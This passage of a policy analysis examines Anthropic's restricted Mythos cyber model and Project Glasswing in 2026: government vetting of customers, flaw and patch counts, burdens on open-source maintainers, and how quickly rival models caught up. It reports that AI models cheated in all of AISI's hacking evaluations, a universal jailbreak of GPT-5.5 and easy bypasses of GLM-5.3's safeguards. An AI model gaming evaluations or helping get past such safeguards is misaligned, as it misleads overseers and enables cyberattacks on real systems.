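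The public evidence favors Stamos and Anthropic in the argument about the bypass. Anthropic itself ran the tests showing that weaker models could do the same things, which warrants some caution, but the government has published nothing that contradicts them. It may have had classified information. Even so, a deadline for repairing the classifier would have dealt with the reported problem while Fable's users kept working.

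Other critics were more concerned about the lack of rules. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, called the result a "backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said the country had had an informal licensing system since Mythos, without consistent rules or limits on state power. In a statement quoted by AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who has co-written a bipartisan bill to regulate AI, said customers were being approved with no law, process or oversight.

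People had said much the same about Anthropic's own choices in April. But a company that Anthropic turned away could try OpenAI, while one that the government rejects may be unable to get access from any American developer. Secret criteria therefore do more harm when the government uses them, and the case for allowing appeals is stronger.

Politics may also have affected the decision. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, after the company insisted on limits to military use of its models, and the two were still in court. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that Amodei stayed in the background during the June talks, which reduced friction, while Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick. Officials also restricted OpenAI, even though it was on much better terms with the administration, which suggests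 that their worry about hacking was real. They treated OpenAI more gently, but it had consulted them before its launch and had no product on sale to recall, so the difference doesn't prove that anyone was punishing Anthropic.

### A framework that outsiders can't read

The White House finished its voluntary framework by the August deadline and kept it private. The Next Web's *The benchmarks are classified. The thresholds are classified* reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. On 4 August officials went over the finished version with selected companies. The framework was supposed to cover how the government protects the models it receives, including how it keeps them confidential and guards against dishonest insiders.

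Keeping the hacking benchmark secret is reasonable, because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to score just below the threshold. Publishing the rules for choosing trusted partners wouldn't help a developer do this, and it would let a hospital or a German software company find out whether it had any chance of early access.

Politico reported that the framework would exempt lower-cost open models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). The exemption would spare small developers a review they could hardly afford, but it would be a serious gap if one of those models became good at hacking.

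By September, a coalition from the left and the right was asking the White House to publish the framework. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that only big companies had read the rules and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

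At the end of that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. They promised stronger internal controls and independent audits. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the agreement had no means of enforcement, and that Trump himself called it "morally binding". The agreement's main points cover how developers supervise their models but don't specify who may use them.

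Government-approved lists have not become the rule for every new model. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that on 1 September Anthropic put Fable 5.1 on general sale and kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners. Officials' clearest remaining role in choosing customers is reviewing applications for Specialized Access jointly with Anthropic. This power is much narrower than the one Lutnick used in June, and the government has an obvious interest in knowing who plans test attacks on critical infrastructure.

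## What partners found and fixed

Anthropic says Project Glasswing's roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by 22 May 2026, six weeks after the launch. It has not published how many the partners fixed. Anthropic's own scan of open-source software is easier to check because the company publishes a count for each stage between a suspected flaw and a patch. By 2 November, that scan had found 37,966 suspected flaws and led to 629 patches.

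Critics often use the name Glasswing for two efforts that worked differently. Partners searched their own software and could repair it without telling anyone. Anthropic searched open-source projects, and their maintainers, many of them volunteers, had to make most of the repairs.

### Partners' own code

Anthropic said most partners had found hundreds of flaws, which fits its total of 10,000, an average of about 200 per partner. Several partners told the company they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Anthropic repeated the total on 2 June, when it quadrupled the number of partners, and does not seem to have published a newer one.

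Anthropic did not explain who rated the severity of these flaws, and the total could change a lot depending on who did. In the open-source scan, human reviewers confirmed only 62.4% of the model's high or critical ratings. If partners relied on the model's ratings without checking them, and the same share were correct, about 6,200 of the 10,000 flaws would actually be high or critical.

For the search itself, partners had a harness, which is software that directs a model through a long job. It helped the model map a codebase, send out helper agents to scan it, sort their findings and write reports. Anthropic's May update included results from several large companies:

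| Company | Result | What Anthropic left out |
|---|---|---|
| Mozilla | Found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 | Severity, number of false alarms |
| Cloudflare | Found 2,000 bugs in its critical systems, 400 of them high or critical | Number fixed |
| Palo Alto Networks | Shipped over five times as many patches as usual in one release | How many came from Mythos Preview |
| Microsoft | Expected the number of new patches to keep growing for some time | Any count |
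| Oracle | Found and fixed flaws several times faster than before | Any count, and which tools it used |

Mozilla's result is the most useful because it is a count of repairs. Cloudflare's team considered the model's false-positive rate better than human testers', but Anthropic gave no figure for either rate. The other three results show that big vendors were repairing more, which could also happen if they were searching harder with all their tools.

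Mythos Preview also had benefits unrelated to patches. It helped one partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million wire transfer after a criminal broke into a customer's email account and made fake phone calls.

Confidentiality agreements partly explain the silence about partners' results. Partners initially asked for them, Tech Brew reported, and Anthropic did not let partners share findings with outside security teams and the public until May. By convention, researchers also withhold the details of a flaw until 90 days after finding it, or about 45 days after a patch comes out, so that users have time to update. But publishing the total number of flaws repaired would not help attackers. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found it strange that so few of the flaws had patches and called Anthropic's refusal to release details a big problem.

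Anthropic had promised a 90-day report by 6 July. Its May update covered much of the intended material at the halfway point, and no separate report seems to have followed in July. That month, Garrity (2026) complained in *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026* that Anthropic's public ledger of open-source findings had not grown since May, although more than 150 findings had passed their disclosure deadline. Anthropic resumed updating the ledger in late August.

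### The open-source scan, stage by stage

Anthropic's models first produce candidates, which *About this dashboard* (Anthropic, 2026) defines as every distinct crash or suspected vulnerability, before anyone has checked it. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce the problem, judges how serious it is and, if it is real, writes a report for the software's maintainers. Anthropic also sends some reports without this check, often because maintainers have asked for everything at once. The maintainers then have to write and release a patch, and users have to install it.

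The table compares the counts that Anthropic (2026) published on 22 May and 2 November for flaws of every severity.

| Stage | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported without review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
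| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Installed by users | No figure | No figure |

The May column covers only Mythos Preview, while the November column includes other Claude models, so the restricted model doesn't account for all of the growth. The number of affected projects rose from 281 to 680.

Maintainers had patched 6% of the reported flaws by May and 12% by November. They patched serious flaws at a higher rate, fixing 75 of the 530 rated high or critical (14%) by May. A critical briefing for company boards (flyingpenguin, 2026) compared those 75 fixes with all 23,019 candidate flaws. This makes the record look worse than it was, because the 75 fixes cover only serious flaws, while the candidates were unchecked and of every severity.

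Patches protect people only once they reach users, and there is no figure for this last stage. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use, and built an exploit that would let an attacker forge security certificates and make a fake bank website look genuine. The library now has a patch, but each device maker still has to ship it to customers. Anthropic warns that a patch may not have reached many users.

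Developers can also write a fix that doesn't reach users. In *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, Bressers (2026) discusses what Nisimi calls backport gaps, where developers have fixed a flaw in the main copy of their code but not in a version they have released.

### Disputes over the counts

Anthropic reports that 94.2% of the findings its outside firms reviewed were real. This rate is weak evidence about the unreviewed findings, because the firms had reviewed only 17% of the total and Anthropic prioritizes findings that look serious. Anthropic also counts a finding as real if someone had already reported it or if the maintainer is unlikely to fix it, for example because an attacker could rarely reach the faulty code.

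Claude models also exaggerate severity. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Claude's and maintainers' severity ratings of the same findings. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Maintainers therefore can't rely on Claude's ratings to decide which problems to deal with first.

The harshest assessment is VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), published on 9 November. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, counted only 217 fixes, of which Anthropic had added just 15 since early September. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked these numbers against Anthropic's dashboard, which shows 629 fixes, and found that the two used different counting methods. VulnCheck counted the findings that Anthropic marks as fixed in its ledger,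 while the dashboard counts every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report.

The dashboard's total was 421 when Garrity looked at it in September. By that measure, maintainers patched another 208 flaws in the two months when VulnCheck counted 15. Repairs were slow but had not stalled. Anthropic could have avoided much of the confusion by making its ledger and dashboard agree.

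### Why repairs fall behind

Searching for flaws has become much faster than dealing with them. Between 22 May and 2 November, the totals on Anthropic's dashboard grew at these average rates:

- 91 candidates a day;
- 27 reviews a day by the outside firms;
- 21 reports a day to maintainers;
- about three patches a day.

At three patches a day, maintainers would need about four years to patch the 4,458 reports that had no patch in November. That overstates the backlog, because some of those reports will never need a patch, but new reports keep arriving. In June, Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* estimated that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years just to report the candidate vulnerabilities it already had.

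Anthropic can speed up the search for flaws by running more copies of a model, but reviewers and maintainers can't speed up their work that way. They must work out whether an attacker can reach the faulty code, check that nobody has already fixed it, and write a safe fix. In May, serious flaws that Mythos Preview had found took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time.

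Maintainers had more than Anthropic's reports to handle. *The next circle of security hell* (Górny, 2026) describes projects flooded with vulnerability reports from "everyone and their chatbot". Górny, who works on the Linux distribution Gentoo, says that even without the junk, maintainers have many reports to assess, and that they need to check the proposed fixes too. By the time a maintainer decides that a flaw is trivial, it may already have an entry in the public CVE catalog with an absurdly high severity score, and users will demand a fix.

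Curl's experience shows how much work a mostly accurate batch of reports can create. In late October, one of its maintainers enrolled the project in OSS Scanner, a free Anthropic service that scans important open-source projects and sends the results without human review. On 5 November, curl received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. Daniel Stenberg, its lead developer, published the verdicts in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, on daniel.haxx.se:

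| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Of the 45 reports, 41 identified a real problem, and Stenberg considered their quality high. One report was completely wrong, and following its advice would have introduced the vulnerability it was meant to prevent. The model's main mistake was calling ordinary bugs vulnerabilities, though part of the disagreement arose because curl had recently raised its bar for low-severity vulnerabilities.

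The team worked through the reports within days, but 11 of the bugs were still waiting for a fix when Stenberg wrote. Many were theoretical problems that no user had run into. Stenberg suggested that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial. The project had already changed its rules on 26 October because of an "avalanche" of reports from all sources. It now takes low- and medium-severity reports only in public, where anyone can help.

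Maintainers who accepted unchecked reports also received many repeats. In October, Anthropic put the number of unchecked reports at nearly 5,000 (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). In November, the dashboard showed 3,225. Anthropic explained that it had stopped counting the many findings that duplicated its others, along with some it had withdrawn. Checking for duplicates before sending the reports would have saved maintainers some work.

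A slower approach can get a much higher share of flaws fixed. Cornelißen's AI scanning project has reported 120 flaws in 15 open-source projects, and 80% of them now have fixes. Cornelißen credits the high fix rate to checking every finding and including a proof that the maintainer can follow. The project is tiny compared with Anthropic's, and Anthropic lacks the people to check findings this carefully at scale.

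### Money and patch-writing tools

Anthropic gave $4 million for open-source security to a few large organizations, with $2.5 million going to Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation, through the Linux Foundation, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. In May it also partnered with Alpha-Omega to help maintainers sort through bug reports.

The cash donations equaled only 4% of Anthropic's $100 million limit on Mythos Preview credits, even though the scarce resource was human time, which credits can't buy.

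In June, Anthropic said it would shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing and fixing them. OSS Scanner, the service announced in Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), partly departs from that plan because it gives maintainers more reports and leaves the checking to them. The service is voluntary, and Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) recommends it only for projects that can already keep up with confirmed serious flaws. Those projects may well prefer to get the findings quickly, but the service doesn't help projects that are already overwhelmed.

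Models can also help with repairs. By June, many Glasswing partners were using Mythos Preview to write patches and check new code before release. Under its disclosure policy, Anthropic includes a candidate patch in its reports to maintainers when its tools produce one, and offers to help finish it. Anthropic's *Claude Security* describes a product that writes a patch for each confirmed finding, which a person must then approve.

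In the first three weeks after Claude Security's launch, companies used it with Opus 4.7, a public model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Open-source maintainers had patched only 97 of the flaws from Anthropic's scan by about the same date. Anthropic says the gap exists mainly because companies can fix their own code directly, while open-source fixes usually have to go through volunteers and coordinated disclosure. This suggests that having staff and authority over the code matters at least as much for faster patching as having the strongest model.

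At curl, a few of the proposed patches were almost exactly right. More often, someone had to read an overlong report and write the fix. A model that writes patches therefore saves some effort, but a maintainer still has to understand the problem well enough to reject a bad patch.

### Would someone have found the flaws anyway?

Public models were already finding serious flaws before Glasswing began. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity, which is almost a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws it fixed in 2025. By then, Claude models had also found more than 500 zero-days in well-tested open-source software.

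Mythos Preview found 271 flaws in Firefox, about 12 times as many as Opus 4.6 found. This is the best public evidence that the restricted model helped a partner. But Anthropic did not report whether the two searches used similar amounts of time and money, so some of the increase may have come from searching longer.

Curl, however, had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by November, and Anthropic's two scans account for at most six of them. After Mythos Preview's spring scan led to one confirmed vulnerability, a community effort found 18 more, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*. Four were of medium severity and the rest low. Stenberg thought that if curl had not asked for the second scan, others with capable AI tools would probably have found and reported the same problems.

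Others found a few of the flaws before Anthropic did. Garrity counted 18 flaws in Anthropic's ledger that already had a patch when Anthropic reported them. AISLE had found one flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report. These cases give only a minimum for how many flaws others would have found anyway, since they leave out every flaw that someone else would have found a month or a year later.

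Anthropic labels a finding in the ledger a duplicate when it matches another of Anthropic's own findings. The roughly 1,650 duplicates therefore aren't evidence of what outsiders would have found, though VulnCheck also treats them as a sign that other people are finding the same flaws.

Many of the minor open-source flaws would probably have been found within a year or so without Mythos Preview. Finding them early was still useful, because an attacker might otherwise have found them first. Outsiders can't estimate, even roughly, how many of the flaws in partners' private code would have been found anyway. A good test would be to run an older public model on the same code with the same budget and harness, then compare the confirmed flaws. A partner such as Cloudflare could do this and publish the totals without revealing details of the flaws.

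### Did attacks rise or fall?

VulnCheck identified 495 newly exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026, 10% more than in the previous six months, but the number of new entries in the CVE catalog grew by 45%. Attackers exploited about 200 vulnerabilities within 31 days of publication, roughly the same as in 2024 and 2025.

Attackers seemed to be getting faster overall. The median time between a flaw's publication and the first known attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days, and AI may shorten it further. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working exploit, so developers can no longer count on a quiet period while they prepare a release.

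Attackers were no more likely to exploit flaws that AI helped to find than other flaws. In VulnCheck's data, they had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws found with AI's help, or 1.3%. By November they had exploited two of the 442 that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic. One of the two was in the publishing software Ghost and let anyone read a site's database without logging in.

VulnCheck takes the low numbers as evidence that the danger was overstated, but a successful program would also produce low numbers, since its purpose was to repair flaws before attackers used them. The timing also limits what the figures can show, because more than half of the six months had passed before Glasswing launched, and few attackers are likely to have had a comparable model by June. Recorded Future (2026), a company that tracks cyber threats, found that most AI-enabled attacks in that period still built on existing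 methods.

These figures don't show whether partners' repairs prevented attacks. Researchers could look for an effect by comparing attacks on products that partners scanned with Mythos Preview to attacks on similar products that nobody scanned with it. They would need to know which products the partners scanned and when the fixes reached users.

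## How long the advantage lasts once competitors ship

Glasswing's partners had a head start only until attackers could get an equal model somewhere else. A rival that builds one has three choices, and they help attackers to very different degrees:

| What the rival does | Who gains the ability | Can the rival withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the model only to vetted customers | More defenders, and anyone who breaks into their accounts | Yes |
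| Sells the model publicly, with safeguards | Anyone who can get past the safeguards | Yes |
| Publishes the weights | Anyone who can pay for the hardware | No |

Within about five months of Anthropic's announcement on 7 April 2026, rivals had sold a model to the public, offered one to vetted defenders, and published the weights of another. OpenAI was selling GPT-5.5 to the public by the end of April and offered vetted defenders a version with fewer restrictions in May. The Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, announced GLM-5.3 in August and later published its weights.

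If a rival company also releases its model only to vetted organizations, the partners' head start hardly shrinks. Defenders whom Anthropic turned away get a second company to ask, but there are also more accounts that someone could steal. Selling the model to the public matters more, because the partners' advantage then depends on how good the rival's safeguards are, and the advantage ends permanently if the rival publishes the model's weights.

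### GPT-5.5 and the 23-day gap

AISI published its test of GPT-5.5 on 30 April (Willison, 2026), 23 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The main test had 95 capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model breaks into a small target system to retrieve hidden text. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the advanced tasks included analyzing compiled software, exploiting memory flaws and attacking encryption. On expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. GPT-5.4 scored 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 48.6%.

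AISI also ran both models on a cyber range called The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network with about 20 machines. The model starts with no passwords and has to complete 32 steps, stealing logins and moving from machine to machine until it reaches a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. GPT-5.5 finished 2 of its 10 runs and Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10. The range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

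Ten runs are too few to rank two models this close together. In later results from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 finished 3. Even that gap could be luck, since two equally good models that finished nine of 20 runs between them would split at least this unevenly about 37% of the time.

Results on Cooling Tower, AISI's range for industrial control systems, are better evidence that Mythos Preview was still ahead. The newer version was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Epoch AI also found that the version partners received was much better than GPT-5.5 at building exploits. The partners therefore kept part of their lead after 30 April, mostly in the hardest attacks.

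GPT-5.5's usefulness to attackers depended on its safeguards, and AISI found a universal jailbreak after six hours of work. The jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request that OpenAI supplied, including long agentic tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version. AISI's testers are more skilled than most criminals, so probably few attackers could have done the same that quickly, though a well-funded group might have.

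The fact that OpenAI was already selling a comparable model doesn't show that the risk was small, although The Decoder cited it to suggest that Anthropic could have skipped its extra caution. Anthropic also had to decide before it could see these results. If anything, the quick jailbreak is a reason to think Anthropic was right to distrust the safeguards available in April.

### Forecasts that were too long

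When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it estimated that another company would need 6 to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking skills, according to Axios. Less than a month later, OpenAI released a model with similar skills by AISI's measure.

On 2 June, Anthropic predicted that many other AI companies would have Mythos-class models in 6 to 12 months, the same range as in its May forecast, and warned that they could release them without safeguards against misuse. Z.ai did roughly that in about three months. The forecast could still be right, since it was about many companies and Z.ai is only one.

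Anthropic could not see what its rivals were developing, which makes it difficult to forecast how long the advantage will last. The skill came with general improvements that every leading developer is pursuing, so a rival wouldn't need a special project to develop it.

Progress was also speeding up. AISI measures the length of hacking tasks that the best models can complete with 80% reliability, based on how long the tasks take human experts. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat even that faster trend. A forecaster who relied on the older figure would have expected rivals to arrive much later than they did.

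### How far behind the open models were

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, measured the lag by finding the older closed model that each open model matched. It used AISI's cyber ranges and 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each task.

| Open-weight model and test | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, short tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
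| DeepSeek V4-Pro, short tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2, The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

AISI concluded that the best open models were 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. This range applies only to the leading open model. On The Last Ones, V4-Pro, another open model, did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model for hacking even when new. CAISI, the US government's testing center, also rated GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 at hacking, which supports the four-month figure.

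If Mythos Preview followed the same pattern, an open equivalent would appear between early August and early November. AISI warned against assuming this, because Mythos Preview had been an unusually large jump.

The lag was shorter for finding flaws than for exploiting them. SecureWorld's *Alert* reported in June that GLM-5.2 already scored in roughly the same range as Mythos on narrow tests of spotting vulnerabilities. For that skill, exclusive access may have given partners a lead of only about ten weeks, if they ever had a clear lead.

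Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it better than GLM-5.2 but far below the best American models, which the institutes tested with their outer safeguards switched off:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, average steps out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
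| ExploitBench, flaws on which the model could run any code it chose, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The top result on ExploitBench is the ability to run any code on the target, which is the most severe outcome because it gives an attacker control. Kimi K3 did not threaten the partners' lead on this measure.

The model completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. That is more worrying than it may look, because an attacker who loses little from a failed attempt doesn't need a reliable model. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten is 65%. On a real network, though, failed attempts might alert the defenders, making repetition riskier.

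Open models can also make repeated attempts cheap. At advertised prices, a full run on one of AISI's ranges cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But a low price does not help with a step the model cannot do at all. AISI could not tell whether the open models stalled because they lacked hacking skill or because they lost track of a long task.

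Irregular, a private tester, found a similar pattern. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that every publicly evaluated model scored zero on Irregular's test of multi-stage attacks at the end of 2025. Closed models began solving parts of it in early 2026, and Kimi K3 later became the first open-weight model to do so. But Kimi K3 solved nothing on Irregular's hardest test, which involves open-ended research on real targets.

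### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, 129 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The company considered the model good enough at hacking to justify holding back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Meanwhile, it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Baptista and Chen quote Gabriel Wagner of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, who believed this was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying open weights.

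In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 matched the best American models at reproducing known flaws but trailed them at building exploits. It scored 84.5% on CyberGym, while *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists 83.8% for Claude Mythos 5 and 83.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, which gives partial credit for progress towards an exploit, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5 and 76.5% for Sol.

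Those models are newer than the one Glasswing's partners received in April. In Anthropic's ExploitBench tests, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 completed an exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. A gap of six could easily be chance, since two equally good models would differ by at least that much about half the time if all the attempts were independent.

Another benchmark, ExploitGym, suggests a bigger difference. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports 105 successes on 869 tasks with a two-hour limit, or 12%. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of 898 in Anthropic's test, or 17%. The comparison is rough because the companies ran slightly different sets of tasks and Z.ai adjusted the time limit for each model's speed. With six hours, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 130 tasks, or 15%, so an attacker who is willing to wait can make up much of the difference.

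Test scores in this field also need some caution because models cheat. AISI said in July that it had found cheating in all its hacking evaluations. Z.ai says it removed web tools and restricted internet access to prevent this.

On 29 September 2026, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models comparable to Mythos Preview had "now arrived". Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, so it has an interest in this comparison. But safeguards matter less for an open model, and Z.ai itself acknowledged that it would lose control over how people altered or used GLM-5.3.

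The weights also help defenders, including those whom Anthropic and OpenAI turned away. A company can run an open model on its own servers without sending its code to anyone. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, after the July break-in. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 flaws, including some in the Linux kernel, and it offers to scan open-source projects. But GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, so few small organizations could run it themselves.

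On 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, pointed out that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. He thought this weakened the case for banning open models (both points are reported in Blanco's Spanish-language article *GLM-5.3*, 2026). The lack of attributed attacks is evidence against the most alarming predictions, but it is weaker evidence against slower harm, because a person who runs the model privately leaves no record with its developer, and investigators often can't tell which model was used to write an exploit.

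Skill is another limit on attackers. In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that much of the AI-written malware researchers had found in real use was poor, and that most criminals did not yet know how to use the models well. This gives defenders some extra time after competitors ship, though nobody has measured how much.

### Removing the dangerous training data

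Before publishing its next model, Moonshot tried to reduce the danger by removing material related to cyberattacks from training, Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. This is one of the few protections that still apply when a stranger runs an open model.

The effect was modest. These are results from Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws:

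| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) described Moonshot's curbs as a response to growing fears about AI-powered hacking. The curbs removed about a sixth of the gain the new model would otherwise have made over Kimi K3 (9.5 of 57.2 percentage points), so the released model was still far better at hacking than the one it replaced. Most of the ability apparently came with better programming in general, which Moonshot wanted to keep.

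The protection may also be temporary. AISI found that the same method worked in open-weight protein models but might not survive fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. If hacking models behave similarly, a capable group could restore some of what Moonshot removed.

In July, Kimi K3 failed to run its own code on any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws. Three months later, its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, solved more than twice as many tasks as K3 on Moonshot's test, which shows how quickly a weak result can become outdated. Moonshot's test can't be compared with ExploitBench, so it doesn't show whether K3.1 Pro has caught up with Mythos Preview.

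### Did rivals copy the American models?

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable. If he is right, Moonshot copied Fable through distillation, which restricted access makes harder.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes the model's uneven test results as consistent with the accusation that it was trained on Claude's answers. Kimi K3 did well on general benchmarks and badly at building exploits. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so Claude's answers would contain plenty of programming but almost no exploits. A model trained on them might have the same gap.

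But the results would look the same if Moonshot had put less effort into hacking. The dates also cast doubt on the accusation as Kratsios made it. Fable 5 was on sale for three days in June and again from 1 July, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. That left about 18 days to collect Fable's answers and train on them. Moonshot could have done some copying in that time, and other Claude models were available for much longer, but the public test scores can't show whether it did.

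GLM-5.3 shows that a developer can gain most of the capability without copied exploits. According to its model card, it uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and every improvement came from later training. That training included hacking tasks in controlled environments, where the model could learn from its successes. Z.ai wrote that the skill developed faster than it expected. Keeping exploits out of a public model's answers may slow a rival that relies on imitating them, but a rival that can build its own practice tasks doesn't need examples from Anthropic.

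### How many flaws a delay lets defenders fix

A simple model shows what a head start of a given length is worth. Suppose defenders learn of all the flaws on the first day, and that each unfixed flaw has the same chance of getting a patch on any later day. If the average delay is 90 days, then

share fixed by day *T* = 1 − e^(−*T*/90)

where e is about 2.718. On these assumptions defenders have fixed 23% of the flaws after 23 days, 74% after four months and 90% after seven. The first period is the gap before AISI's test of GPT-5.5, and the other two are the ends of AISI's range for open-weight models.

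The 90 days is an assumption, and the answer changes a lot with it:

| Average delay before a patch | Fixed after 23 days | Fixed after 4 months | Fixed after 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 54% | 98% | More than 99% |
| 90 days | 23% | 74% | 90% |
| 180 days | 12% | 49% | 69% |
| 365 days | 6% | 28% | 44% |

A company that typically fixes a flaw in its code within a month will have fixed nearly all of them before open-weight models catch up, even if that takes only four months. An organization that typically takes a year will still have more than half its flaws after seven months. The same head start therefore helps Mozilla far more than it helps a volunteer project or a maker of industrial controllers.

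Patches protect users only once installed, and installing them takes time too. Suppose users need another 90 days on average to install each one, again with a constant daily chance. The share of flaws with a patch installed after *T* days is then 1 − (1 + *T*/90)e^(−*T*/90), which is 3% after 23 days, 38% after four months and 68% after seven.

Even 90 days looks optimistic for open-source software. By 2 November, 209 days after the launch, maintainers had patched 12% of the flaws reported to them in Anthropic's scan. If the reports arrived steadily over that time, the model implies an average delay of about two years. The true figure is probably lower, since some reports will never need a patch. In May, Anthropic gave a much shorter average of two weeks for serious flaws, but that average presumably includes only flaws already patched, which favors the quickest repairs.

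The model also leaves out flaws that partners found after April. Defenders had only weeks to fix a flaw found in July before GLM-5.3 appeared. Some flaws are also more urgent than others, so if defenders start with the worst ones, fixing 74% of the flaws could remove much more than 74% of the danger.

### Did competition widen access?

Anthropic's explanation suggests that it did. In its 2 June announcement, the company cited the expected spread of Mythos-class models as a reason for defenders to adapt quickly, and said it was working "as quickly as we can" to offer the model's abilities more widely. It expanded Glasswing that day and put Fable 5 on general sale a week later, 40 days after AISI published its results for GPT-5.5.

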